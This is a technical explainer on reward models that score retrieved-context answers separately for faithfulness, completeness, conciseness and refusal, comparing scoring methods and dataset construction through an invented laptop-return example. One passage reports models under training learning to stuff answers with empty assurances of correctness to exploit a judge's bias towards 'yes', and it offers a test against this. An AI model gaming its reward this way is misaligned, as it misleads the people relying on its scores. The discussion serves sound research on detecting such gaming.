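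The cycle comes from combining a tolerance with a second criterion. Hüyük and colleagues construct a similar three-point cycle from two reward functions and prove that a single reward function stays transitive even with a tolerance. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that people's judgments may also be intransitive, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. A training set will seldom contain all three comparisons of the same answers, so a developer could easily mistake the contradiction for careless labelling.

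In some of their test pairs, Xu and colleagues compare completeness only between summaries with perfect faithfulness scores, which avoids the question of tolerance. A deployed assistant will also produce answers with faithfulness scores such as 0.90 and 0.86, where the question does arise.

It is also unclear whether people apply the hierarchy strictly. Xu and colleagues take the 411 summary pairs as support for their order, because the winner was at least as factual as the loser more often than it was more complete or more concise. But 301 of those pairs had equal factuality scores, and in the other 110 one summary was more factual. The less factual summary won in about 6% of all pairs, or roughly 25, which is more than a fifth of those 110. These labels fit a compromise between criteria better than a strict order.

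### Thresholds and weighted sums

A fixed threshold removes the cycle. If the shop accepts any answer with faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ranks the accepted answers by completeness, A and B pass and C fails. The order is then B, A, C, which a single score could represent.

But the threshold needs an absolute faithfulness scale, which pairwise training does not provide. Shifting all three faithfulness scores by 0.04 leaves every difference between them unchanged, yet it changes the winner:

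| Shift for this context | Faithfulness of A, B, C | Answers that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.86, 0.82, 0.78 | A | A |
| 0 | 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 | A, B | B |
| +0.04 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 | A, B, C | C |

The 0.05 tolerance has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It uses only differences, so the shift doesn't affect it, but it permits cycles.

Developers more often use a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results. A weighted sum gives every answer one number, so it cannot produce a cycle. If the weights are fixed, shifting one criterion's score by the same amount for every answer in a given context does not change their order.

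A weighted sum lets completeness make up for unfaithfulness. With weights of 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.3 for completeness, a complete answer with 40% of its claims unsupported scores 0.72, which is higher than the 0.69 for Draft A, where only 10% are unsupported.

Raising the weight on faithfulness limits such trades but does not reproduce the tolerance. For any faithfulness gap above 0.05 to outweigh any gain in completeness, the shop would have to weight faithfulness at least 20 times as heavily. A gap of 0.04, which the shop wanted to ignore, would then outweigh a gain of almost 0.8 in completeness.

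A weighted sum also cannot reproduce the threshold's choice of B, because draft B is exactly halfway between A and C on both criteria and its total is therefore always halfway between theirs. A wins if faithfulness has more than about 88% of the weight, and C wins if faithfulness has less.

Hüyük and colleagues found a practical difference between a weighted sum and an ordered rule in US liver transplant data. They inferred priorities from which patients on the 2019 waiting list received organs, using estimates of each patient's need and expected benefit. With the single weighted score, a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need, but in their model with two ordered scores and tolerances, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. They consider the ordered model's result consistent with US practice, which offers organs first to the sickest patients.

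Wang and colleagues propose replacing the plain weighted sum with a formula that rewards answers for being good on every criterion. For each criterion, they subtract the reference score from the answer's score, convert the result to the probability of beating the reference, and add the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both faithfulness and completeness, while another has a 45% chance on faithfulness and 99% on completeness. The two answers' raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum. Multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second.

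This penalises a weak criterion without a sharp cut-off, but it still needs a separate score and a suitable reference for each criterion, and it assumes that judgments on the criteria are independent for a given answer. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so they did not have to extract two criteria from one overall score.

### When one score is enough

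If the shop always wants the same balance between faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, it may not need a separate score for each criterion, because a reward model can learn that balance directly.

This is right if the policy ranks answers without cycles, the training labels follow the policy, and the training pairs include the conflicts that matter. In the laptop example, one training comparison between "You have 14 days" and the fuller answer with the invented label would have ruled out one of the two weightings. The shop must also use the scores only to compare answers to the same question and context, as in best-of-N selection, where it doesn't matter that the scores have no fixed zero.

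A fixed policy allows more comparisons to be decided but does not guarantee that the decisions are correct. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings. Some comparisons were clear-cut because one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Setting limits on the permitted weights let them decide another 2.5% of comparisons. The verdicts disagreed with the human raters on 3.9% of these newly decided pairs, compared with 0.9% of the clear-cut ones.

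How people score each criterion can matter more than the decision rule that turns those scores into an overall choice. On another dataset, MultiPref, Pan and colleagues kept the decision rule fixed but replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average of other raters' scores. Disagreement with the original rater's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. A team that fixes its trade-offs therefore also needs annotators who agree on what counts as faithful or complete.

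One score is no longer enough when the shop wants to reject unfaithful answers across all questions, find out why an answer scored badly, or change its priorities without retraining the model. Separate scores can come from several output heads or from labels on single answers. With them, a shop that later preferred shorter answers would only have to change the rule that combines the scores.

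## Ways to obtain a score for each criterion

A developer who wants a faithfulness score can specify that criterion through a separate output head, a sentence in the model's input, a separate detector, or a yes-or-no question to a language model. A fifth method specifies no criterion and instead measures how much more likely an answer becomes when the documents are present.

Two answers to the laptop question serve as the example for all five. The short one is "You have 14 days from delivery." The fuller one gives the 14 days and the 10% fee for an opened box, but also promises a free return label, which the policy doesn't mention. The short answer is more faithful and the fuller one is more complete, so good scores for faithfulness and completeness should rank them in opposite orders. All model scores for the shop's answers in this section are invented.

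### One output head per criterion

An ordinary classifier reward model multiplies the last hidden state by one set of weights. A multi-head model keeps the same network and adds a set of weights for each criterion k:

sₖ(c, q, r) = wₖ · h(c, q, r) + bₖ

Here h is the hidden state, wₖ holds the weights for criterion k, and bₖ is a constant. An annotator rates each answer individually, giving it a number yₖ on every criterion. A typical loss adds up the squared errors, Σₖ (sₖ − yₖ)². Because this loss compares each score with a rating, a score of 3 means roughly what the annotators meant by a 3.

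On a scale from 0 to 4, the faithfulness head might score the short answer 3.7 and the fuller answer 2.6, while the completeness head might score the short answer 1.9 and the fuller answer 3.6. One pass through the network produces all the scores, so this method needs the least compute when there are several criteria.

The best-known early example is ArmoRM, from 2024. According to the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models (Nadaf, 2026), ArmoRM's head predicts scores for 19 objectives, and an extra component weights them according to the prompt. The overall reward is the sum of gₖ(prompt) × sₖ over all objectives, where sₖ is the score for objective k and gₖ is its weight. A developer who wants only one objective can use its score and ignore the weights.

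Ratings are harder to obtain than the architecture. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains its heads on HelpSteer2, which has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity is roughly the opposite of conciseness, but correctness differs from faithfulness, and none of the five ratings covers refusal for lack of evidence. The shop would have to collect its own ratings, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes this need for goal-specific training as the main drawback of multi-objective reward models.

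A newer design makes it easier to add a criterion. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which assesses research questions, keeps its language model frozen and trains only a small transformer head for each objective on human annotations. Each head takes the hidden states of the last 50 tokens and outputs a probability for each possible label. The heads need about 300 MB of GPU memory in total. Because the network is frozen, the shop could add a fifth criterion without changing the scores for the other four. However, a head can only use information the network already represents. If the hidden states don't show whether the passage mentions a return label, training the head can't recover that information.

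The typical failure of multi-head models is that the heads measure the same thing. Suppose annotators gave faithfulness and completeness the same rating for 95% of the training answers. A completeness head that copied the faithfulness score would be right on those 95%, so only the other 5% would train it to distinguish the two criteria.

Training the heads alongside an overall preference score can make this worse. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* combines the two on a shared network. When the overall score favours one answer, training gradually shifts the attribute heads towards that answer too. The paper presents this as an advantage because it reduces the influence of stylistic biases on the final choice. But it is a risk for a shop that wants an independent conciseness score. If the overall winner is usually the longer answer, the conciseness head will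 start to reward length.

The size of a score gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's scale. On helpfulness pairs from RewardBench, Nadaf found that the two answers' scores differed by an average of 6.4 for a single-head Skywork classifier and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Both models ranked about 94% of a separate diagnostic set correctly, so the smaller gap did not indicate a worse model. Training on ratings gives each head a more meaningful zero than training on preference pairs, but the HelpSteer experiments showed that even models trained on ratings can need a new cut-off on new data.

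### The criterion as part of the input

A developer can write the criterion into the input and keep a single output instead of adding a head. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as returning a score S(P, Q, X) for how well a candidate answer X to a question Q follows any written principle P. The principle may combine several criteria in order of priority, and the model should handle principles that were not in its training data. The definition doesn't specify whether the score comes from an output head or from generated text.

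*RLBFF* (2025) gets the number in a single step. It trains Llama-3.3-70B to predict "Yes" or "No" for a given prompt, response and principle, and takes the difference between the two log-probabilities as the reward. This looks like a generative judge, but the calculation is the same as a classifier's. A language model gives each token a raw score by multiplying the hidden state by that token's own weights, u. Turning raw scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same term from all of them, and this term cancels:

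log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h(k, c, q, r)

The right-hand side is a linear head with weights u_Yes − u_No, applied to an input that includes the criterion k, so *RLBFF* calls this a scalar reward model. The head's initial weights already encode the difference between "Yes" and "No", unlike those of an ordinary new head, which are meaningless at first.

For the principle "every claim in the answer has support in the policy", the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.88 for the short answer and 0.27 for the fuller one, with the rest on "No". The scores are ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99 and ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −0.99. If the principle instead requires all the essential facts, the probabilities might be 0.35 and 0.90, which give scores of −0.62 and 2.20. Changing the principle therefore reverses the ranking, even with the same model weights and answers.

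This version needs labels that mark whether a single answer meets a given criterion. A score of zero means that the model assigns equal probability to "Yes" and "No", so zero is a natural first cut-off for the shop to test. A developer who only has preference pairs can use the Bradley–Terry loss with the criterion in both inputs, but zero then loses this meaning.

The pairs must also include reversals, in which the same two answers have different winners under different criteria. The laptop pair would appear twice, with the short answer winning on faithfulness and the fuller one on completeness. A model that ignores the criterion gives the pair a margin of m in one case and −m in the other, so its total loss can't fall below 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, whereas a model that uses the criterion can bring the total close to zero.

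Scoring four criteria takes four passes, but the later ones can need little compute. If the model processes text from left to right, a developer can put the criterion after the passage, question and answer, and reuse the computation for everything before it. If the criterion comes first, the model has to process all three again for each criterion.

The typical failure is that the criterion affects the score too little, or that its effect depends on the wording. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested wording on generative reward models. Self-written principles barely improved the models' results. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and scores, and kept only the principles whose scores agreed with the known correct answers. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, replacing the self-written principles with the filtered ones raised one model's result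 from 64.0 to 68.0 and another's from 75.9 to 77.8. Because the filter used the correct answers, a developer who has to choose the wording in advance will probably gain less.

*RewardAnything* also introduces RABench, a benchmark for how well reward models adapt to written principles. A good score on RABench would suggest that a model follows new principles, but the shop would still have to check that the model compares answers with the policy. Results for *RLBFF* also depend on the choice of principle, because the evaluation used the principle that best described each test category.

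### A separate detector for one criterion

A developer can also use a model that measures only one criterion. MiniCheck is a hallucination detector, which estimates the probability that a document supports a statement:

f(c, a) = P(context c supports statement a)

For an answer with m claims, the developer can average the m probabilities or take the minimum. In the laptop example, the detector might give the 14 days 0.96, the fee 0.93 and the free label 0.08. The short answer scores 0.96 either way, while the fuller answer scores 0.66 by the average and 0.08 by the minimum. Averaging counts one invented claim in ten as a small fault, but taking the minimum counts it as a failure of the whole answer.

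A detector needs statements labelled as supported or unsupported, which are slow to produce. *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, which trains a generative model for a related task, had one annotator compare each sentence with the documents. A second annotator then used web searches and reference works to check whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason. About 87% of the answers were correct, so the model had few errors to learn from.

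The finer labels helped models find incorrect sentences. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of incorrect sentences it finds with the share of the sentences it flags that are actually incorrect. A model trained on whole-answer scores reached 0.26, and one trained on sentence-level correctness reached 0.32. Adding the faithfulness labels and written reasons raised this to 0.34, which is still low, though finding factual errors is harder than checking a sentence against a supplied passage.

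Xu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on their response pairs by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two responses. It picked the more faithful response in 83.2% of question-answering pairs and 70.4% of summary pairs. OpenAI's o1 scored 84.4% and 59.2%, but on consistent accuracy, a stricter measure that requires the judge to pick the right response in both presentation orders. Averaged over the two orders, o1's accuracy on summaries could have been as high as 79.6%. MiniCheck is clearly useful for judging faithfulness, but these figures don't establish that it beats a strong judge on summaries.

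Refusals gave a very different result. MiniCheck scored the substantive answer above the refusal in 93.6% of pairs when the context contained the answer, and in 79.6% when it didn't. It was therefore right on only 20.4% of the pairs where refusing was correct.

Xu and colleagues don't explain this failure, but the detector's task suggests a likely cause. A refusal such as "The policy gives no return period for laptops" is a claim about the whole document. If the search step found only the phone policy, there is no text about laptops for the detector to match. Missing information is usually a sign that a claim is unsupported, but it is what makes this refusal true.

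The wrong answer may also resemble the context more closely than the correct refusal does. If the phone policy allows 30 days, "You have 30 days to return your laptop" differs from a supported statement by one word. A detector might score the wrong answer 0.41 and the correct refusal 0.22. The refusals in this test name the missing information, which adds words that aren't in the context.

One remedy is to judge refusals with a different estimate, the probability a that the context contains the answer to the question. A refusal scores 1 − a and a substantive answer scores a, so if a is 0.1 for the phone policy, the refusal scores 0.9 and a substantive answer scores 0.1. The support detector is then used only to compare substantive answers with each other. This approach needs a second model, trained on pairs of questions and contexts labelled as answerable or not, and a reliable way to recognise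 refusals.

A developer might get a completeness score by reversing the detector's inputs. The answer takes the place of the document, and the statements to check are the essential facts from the passage, which someone still has to choose. The short answer supports the 14 days (0.95) but not the fee (0.04), so it averages about 0.50. The fuller answer supports both (0.95 and 0.94) and averages about 0.95.

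Combining separate scores can also go wrong on completeness. Xu and colleagues tested RAGAS, an evaluator that scores single answers with prompted language models and embeddings (numerical representations of text). It was right on 60.0% of the correct refusals, far more than MiniCheck, but on only about 23% of the completeness pairs. In that comparison, completeness counted only if RAGAS scored the two answers as equally faithful, so small differences in faithfulness may have decided many pairs.

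### The probability of "yes"

A developer without labels can ask an existing language model whether an answer meets the criterion and use the probability of "yes" as the score. *RLBFF* uses a similar method but trains the model for the task.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, set out the general formula. They ask K questions of J evaluator models and combine the probabilities:

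score = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

Here pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired reply to question k, and the developer sets the weights vⱼ and wₖ by hand. For faithfulness, the questions are whether the context supports the answer, even if the answer seems wrong, and whether the solution uses only information from the context. The experiment adds a third question, whether the answer exactly matches a reference answer given to the evaluator, so that version needs labels.

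The two faithfulness questions can get different replies. For the short laptop answer, the probabilities of "yes" might be 0.94 and 0.90. For the fuller answer, they might be 0.71, because the passage supports most of it, and 0.30, because the free label comes from elsewhere. With equal weights, the scores are ln 0.94 + ln 0.90 ≈ −0.17 and ln 0.71 + ln 0.30 ≈ −1.55. A developer who asked only the first question would see a much smaller gap between the two answers.

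The sum of the logarithms has a maximum of zero and no minimum, so one very low probability can outweigh several high ones. To report faithfulness on its own, a developer can use the plain probability, which is easier to read. Before taking a value of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten such answers are faithful, the developer needs to check the probabilities on labelled answers.

Rentschler and Roberts use only the probability of the desired reply, which can cause a problem when the evaluator gives some probability to other words. For example, the evaluator might assign probabilities of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.10 to "no" for one answer, and 0.65 and 0.35 for another. The second answer gets the higher score, even though the odds of "yes" against "no" are 6 to 1 for the first and only about 1.9 to 1 for the second. *RLBFF* avoids this by taking the difference between the two log-probabilities. Rentschler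 and Roberts reduce the problem by telling the evaluator to reply only with yes or no between special markers.

Each evaluator scores a question in one forward pass, without writing an explanation. If the questions come after the answer, the evaluator can process the context once and reuse that computation for every question. The evaluator can be small. Rentschler and Roberts used models with about 4 billion parameters for most of their experiments.

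To reward brevity, Rentschler and Roberts asked a language model whether a solution was between 200 and 500 characters long. They included the measured length in the prompt, so the model only had to check whether that number fell within the range. A simple rule could have made the same check without a language model. Neither method would distinguish a necessary sentence about the 10% fee from an unnecessary one about phones.

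The typical failure is a bias towards agreement. A language model may be more likely to reply "yes" to a confident answer, whatever the passage says, and a model trained on these scores can learn to exploit this. In long runs, Rentschler and Roberts saw solutions fill up with empty assurances that the answer was correct. A developer can test for this bias before training by adding "The policy clearly confirms this" to an unfaithful answer and checking whether the score rises.

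### Likelihood scores

A language model can also score an answer without judging it. It calculates a probability for each token of the answer, given the question, the documents D and the earlier tokens. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole answer:

S(r | D) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | earlier tokens, q, D)

Log-likelihood is a poor measure of quality on its own. Every extra token adds a negative term, so short and predictable answers score best. The short laptop answer might have a log-likelihood of −6 and the fuller one −40, even if every claim in both were faithful.

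Comparing the likelihood with and without the evidence removes some of this bias. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, remove one supporting document at a time and find the one whose removal makes the answer least likely. The gain is the difference that this document makes:

E(r) = S(r | D) − min S(r | D without d), where the minimum is over the supporting documents d

They then divide by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, T, and set the reward to zero if the gain doesn't exceed a threshold τ:

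reward = E(r) / √T if E(r) > τ, and 0 otherwise

For the laptop question, the policy passage is the only supporting document. If removing it lowers the short answer's log-likelihood from −6 to −11, the gain is 5. The fuller answer's log-likelihood might fall from −40 to −58, giving a gain of 18. With lengths of 9 and 36 tokens and a low threshold, the rewards are 5 / 3 ≈ 1.67 and 18 / 6 = 3.0.

The fuller answer scores higher, even though it is less faithful. Its gain of 18 might consist of 5 for the return period, 14 for the fee and −1 for the free label. The fee adds a lot because it was very hard to guess without the passage. The label was about equally likely with or without the passage, so inventing it barely lowers the score. The likelihood gain measures how much an answer draws on the evidence, which combines faithfulness with some completeness.

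The length correction can also change which answer scores higher. Dividing by T instead of √T gives the short answer 0.56 and the fuller one 0.50. Tan and colleagues chose √T after comparing the alternatives in training. Omitting the correction led to long, repetitive answers, and dividing by T held back learning.

A supported claim can have a small gain if the model would have guessed it anyway. Many shops allow 14 days, so the model may find the short answer almost as likely without the policy. This lowers the answer's score, even though the answer is just as faithful. Tan and colleagues point out that their reward can also favour answers that are faithful but wrong. In one version, they multiply it by a correctness score so that a wrong answer gets zero.

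The method needs no ratings or preference pairs, but someone has to mark which documents support the answer. It also has no natural way to score a correct refusal, because when no document contains the answer, there is no supporting document to remove.

For each answer, the model needs one pass with all the documents and another for each supporting document. Eight draft answers with two supporting documents would take 24 passes. All of them run through the model that writes the answers, which may be much larger than a detector. Tan and colleagues name this extra computation as a limitation.

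Likelihood scores come from the answer-writing model itself, not from a classifier head trained on labels to recognise a good answer, so the same answer can get a different score after a training step. The scale also has no upper limit. Before combining the reward with correctness, Tan and colleagues rescale it within each group of answers, so that the lowest reward becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The best of eight answers would therefore get about 1 even if all eight were unfaithful.

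### Judges as a source of scores and labels

Shan and Shao let a language-model judge, a verifier or a reward model score each criterion in a weighted sum. Several systems from 2026 mix these methods and tend to use a judge where the score depends on the input.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes this division explicit for Chinese legal answers. It scores writing style with fixed rules because style can be measured from the answer alone. One rule measures how closely the answer's use of legal terms matches that in real judgments. A judge scores the criteria that depend on the case. It receives the question and the answer but no reference answer, and gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision, which the system then averages. For legal reasoning, *LexReward* uses rules where the task prescribes the steps and a judge where it doesn't.

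Judges often give the same score to answers of different quality. Cai and colleagues therefore used the judge scores to build preference pairs, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model for each of the three dimensions with the Bradley–Terry loss. The judge supplies the criterion, and the classifier gives a finer score that takes less compute to produce but again has no common zero.

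They tested both by selecting among five candidate answers and measuring how well the selected answer did on legal tasks. Using the classifier instead of the judge's scores raised the average result from 60.3 to 66.3 for legal content and from 47.8 to 50.5 for reasoning. A general Skywork classifier of the same size, without their criterion-specific training, scored 68.0 and 50.2, so the new classifiers were about as useful as a good general one. This test can't show whether they separate the criteria better, because an answer with better legal content will often have better reasoning too.

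Cai and colleagues also merged the three classifiers into one by adding up their weight changes from training. The result for legal content barely changed, at 65.8, but the result for reasoning fell to 46.8, below the judge's own scores, and accuracy on style pairs fell from 81.8% to 69.8%. The weight changes had almost no overlap, but this did not guarantee that the merged classifier would preserve performance on each criterion.

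Other recent systems divide the work in similar ways. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen judge with 31 billion parameters to score four aspects of reasoning, such as clarity and whether the steps are valid. Each score can only be 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, which makes ties likely. The paper scores conciseness by length. When training a model to be concise, it rewards short answers only if they are correct.

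In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent supervises another agent on data science tasks. The supervisor estimates each criterion's importance and the probability that the work meets it. It reports only criteria with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6, fixed cut-offs that raw Bradley–Terry scores couldn't support.

Separate classifiers remain in use for narrow criteria. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores harmlessness with a frozen toxicity classifier and everything else with rules. It scores helpfulness by word count, capped at 120 or 150 words depending on the dataset, so the helpfulness score favors longer answers while the conciseness score favors shorter ones. If a shop used such rules for completeness and conciseness, both scores would mostly measure length.

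### Choosing a method

The shop can use different methods for different criteria. It could start with an answerability model for refusals and a support detector for faithfulness, since it can check their scores against labels on single answers. Completeness and conciseness depend more on the question, so a judge could label pairs of answers on each criterion, and the shop could use those pairs to train a scalar model that takes the criterion as part of its input.

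The scores would still be on different scales, so they could not simply be added. Each pair of example scores in the table lists the short laptop answer's score first and the fuller answer's second. The first four methods rank the short answer higher, as a faithfulness score should, while the likelihood gain ranks the fuller answer higher.

| Method | Labels it needs | Cost per answer | Scale and example scores (invented) | Typical failure | Suitable when |
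|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per criterion | Ratings of single answers on every criterion | One pass for all criteria | Rating from 0 to 4: 3.7 / 2.6 | Heads learn the same thing | The criteria are fixed and ratings are available |
| Criterion in the input | Yes-or-no labels for each criterion, or pairs whose winner changes with it | One pass per criterion, less if computation is reused | Log-odds, with zero at even odds if trained on yes-or-no labels: 1.99 / −0.99 | The criterion has too little effect, or the wording matters too much | Criteria change often |
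| Separate detector | Statements marked as supported or unsupported | One pass per claim | Probability from 0 to 1, averaged over claims: 0.96 / 0.66 | Correct refusals get low scores | Faithfulness matters most and another model handles refusals |
| Probability of "yes" | None to start, but some to check the scores | One pass per question and evaluator | Sum of log-probabilities, at most zero: −0.17 / −1.55 | Confident wording raises the score | There are no labels yet |
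| Likelihood gain (not a classifier) | Documents marked as supporting the answer | One pass, plus one per supporting document | No upper limit, and changes with the model: 1.67 / 3.0 | Known facts gain little and invented ones lose little | The aim is to make a model use its documents more |

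## Building training pairs that make the score depend on the context

Most of these methods learn from labelled answers, and a classifier can often predict the labels from shortcuts such as length or writing style, without using the documents. To rule these out, a developer needs pairs in which only the documents reliably show which answer is better.

Coman and colleagues built pairs from general web questions, and Franzone and colleagues built theirs from questions about criminal law. Both teams had language models write and label the answers, then chose pairs by fixed rules.

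### From web questions to preference pairs

Coman and colleagues started with MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search-engine questions. Each question comes with ten short web passages, and labels mark which of them contributed to the reference answer.

About 38% of the questions have no answer in their passages. The researchers considered these too easy as refusal cases, so they made harder ones. They tried to trace each contributing passage to its full web page in a collection of about 10 million documents. If they couldn't trace all of them, they marked the question as unanswerable. The remaining context is often on the right subject but lacks a fact that the answer needs. In the shop's case, the search step would have found the pages on laptop repairs and phone returns but not the one on laptop returns.

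This rule can mislabel questions. If two passages each contain the whole answer and only one is missing, the question is still answerable, and the pair would reward a wrong refusal. Developers who copy the method should check the remaining passages for the answer.

About 500,000 questions were left. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight language model, corrected their grammar and labelled each one by subject, popularity, how quickly its answer goes out of date and how much reasoning it requires. The researchers dropped questions that the model flagged as unclear, harmful or based on a false premise. They then sampled 50,000 questions across combinations of these labels and answer lengths, starting with the rarest. Simple factual questions made up 66% of the 500,000 but only 25% of the final set, while questions that require linking several facts rose from 1% to 8%.

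Fifteen open-weight models wrote the answers. Their prompt instructed them to use only the passages and to reply with a fixed sentence if the passages weren't sufficient. Using several models trains the classifier on a range of realistic mistakes that a developer would struggle to invent.

DeepSeek-V3 then labelled each answer in three ways. It judged whether the answer attempted the question or declined. It graded relevance by comparing the answer with the reference answer. For factuality, it marked each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of no support. The factuality label really measures faithfulness, because the model compared the sentences only with the passages. The researchers used these labels to choose pairs:

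| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Relevant and supported | Irrelevant, or relevant but unsupported |
| Unanswerable | Declines | Attempts an answer |

They also balanced how often each model supplied the better and worse answers. If one model had written most of the better answers, the classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style. Each time they used a model's answer as the better or worse one, they multiplied the model's weight for that role by 0.9, making it less likely to be picked for that role again. In the final set, where an even share would be 6.7%, each model wrote between 6.1% and 7.3% of the better answers and between 5.6% and 8.7% of the worse ones.

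The result was 5,000 pairs, 90% of them on answerable questions. The researchers used 4,000 for training and 500 each for development and testing.

Two of the pairs printed in the paper show how automatic labels can go wrong. In one, the question is how Oprah Winfrey built schools, and the preferred answer copies the three retrieved passages word for word. This passes any check for support but doesn't answer the question. In the other, the preferred answer begins with the model's long reasoning ("Okay, so I need to figure out where..."). The labelling instructions told DeepSeek-V3 to ignore such reasoning, but it remained in the text that the classifier scored. Two examples don't show how common these problems are. Coman and colleagues did not compare the labels with human judgments, and they note that using one model to label both questions and answers may introduce bias.

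### What the classifiers learned from the pairs

Coman and colleagues trained four classifiers with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each for four passes over the data using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Training took 3 to 8 GPU-hours per classifier, while labeling the questions and writing and labeling the answers took almost 500.

On the test set by Xu and colleagues, the four classifiers scored between 70.0% and 75.2%, while the best of four general classifiers scored 59.7%. (The paper gives the top score as 75.2% in some places and 75.5% in another.) On RAG-RewardBench, another test for RAG, the four classifiers did worse than the general ones. With only 500 training pairs, their average score on the test set by Xu and colleagues already beat most of the general classifiers, and with 1,000 pairs it beat all of them. The average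 peaked at 4,000 pairs.

To see whether the documents mattered, the researchers also trained the classifiers without them. The largest classifier's score fell to 56.9%, and the other three scored between 52.3% and 56.6%. The table compares both versions of the largest classifier with the four general ones.

| Test pairs | General classifiers | 24B, trained with documents | 24B, trained without documents |
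|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, context has the answer | 78.8–92.8% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| Refusal, context lacks the answer | 8.0–31.2% | 81.6% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 71.2–76.8% | 87.2% | 72.8% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2–67.6% | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Completeness, question answering | 46.8–64.4% | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7–72.9% | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Conciseness, question answering | 16.1–52.5% | 76.5% | 59.6% |
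| Conciseness, summaries | 38.1–49.6% | 57.0% | 43.0% |

The largest drop was on questions the context could not answer. A classifier trained without documents can't learn when a refusal is right. Since 90% of the training pairs have answerable questions, it probably learned to always prefer an answer over a refusal.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the documents, because when Coman and colleagues removed them, they also stopped using the factuality label to choose pairs. The preferred answers no longer had to be supported, so some of the fall of about 18 points may come from worse pairs. An experiment that isolated the effect of the documents would keep the same pairs and remove only the documents from the input.

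That experiment would also reveal shortcuts in the data. If a classifier scores well above 50% on new pairs without the documents, the questions and answers alone contain clues to the winner. On the researchers' own 500 test pairs, the versions trained without documents scored between 51.4% and 55.2%, compared with 77.4% to 83.4% for the versions trained with them. This is encouraging, but the two groups were trained on differently chosen pairs.

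The researchers did not label conciseness, and they covered completeness only indirectly, through a relevance grade that penalised omissions. Even so, all four classifiers scored at least 71% on conciseness in question answering, where no general classifier scored above 53%. On completeness in summaries, all four scored lower than every general classifier.

A preference for short answers could explain both changes, though this is an inference, because Coman and colleagues don't report the lengths of the better and worse answers. Their labelling could easily produce such a preference. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being supported and one unsupported sentence fails an answer, a two-sentence answer passes 81% of the time and a six-sentence answer 53%. Long answers would then lose more often, and the classifier could learn to score them lower.

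The completeness scores in question answering are evidence against this explanation. A simple preference for short answers should have lowered them too, but they were about as high as those of the better general classifiers. Each group has only about 250 test pairs, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Comparing the lengths of the better and worse answers in the training data would help settle the question.

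### A legal dataset with a length problem

Franzone and colleagues had only 100 questions, written by experts on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each came with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal reference work of 4,876 passages.

To get more examples from each question, the researchers paired it with six different contexts of ten passages each. Three contexts contain the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contain only distractors. The researchers chose distractors at random, by keyword search or by a search for similar meaning. They never took them from the same part of the book as the supporting passage, so a neighbouring passage was unlikely to supply the answer. This makes the distractor-only contexts more reliably unanswerable than contexts that depend on which web pages happen to be missing.

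The choice of distractors affects how useful the contexts are. When a context lacked the supporting passage, the answer-writing models correctly refused 95% of the time with random distractors, but only about 74% of the time with distractors from either search. A preference pair needs one good answer and one bad one, so a context produces no pairs if every model handles it correctly.

Four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters wrote 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, labelled each answer for refusal, faithfulness, correctness and completeness. The first label, in that order, on which two answers differed decided the winner. If the context lacked the supporting passage, only refusal counted. Pairing the four answers within each context gave 3,600 comparisons, and 1,220 pairs remained after the researchers discarded ties. They split the data by question, so no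 question appeared in both the training and test sets.

Refusal determined which response was preferred in 957 of these pairs (78%), faithfulness in 169, correctness in 56 and completeness in 38. A reward model trained on this mixture will mostly learn when to refuse.

Because language models supplied all the labels, the researchers repeated the labelling with three other models. The winner stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 1.2%. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal but much less on whether it was faithful, and no legal expert checked the labels.

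The refusals created a length problem because they were much shorter than the answers. When the context contained the answer, the better response averaged 94 tokens and the mistaken refusal averaged 11. When it didn't, the correct refusal averaged 12 tokens and the unsupported answer averaged 104.

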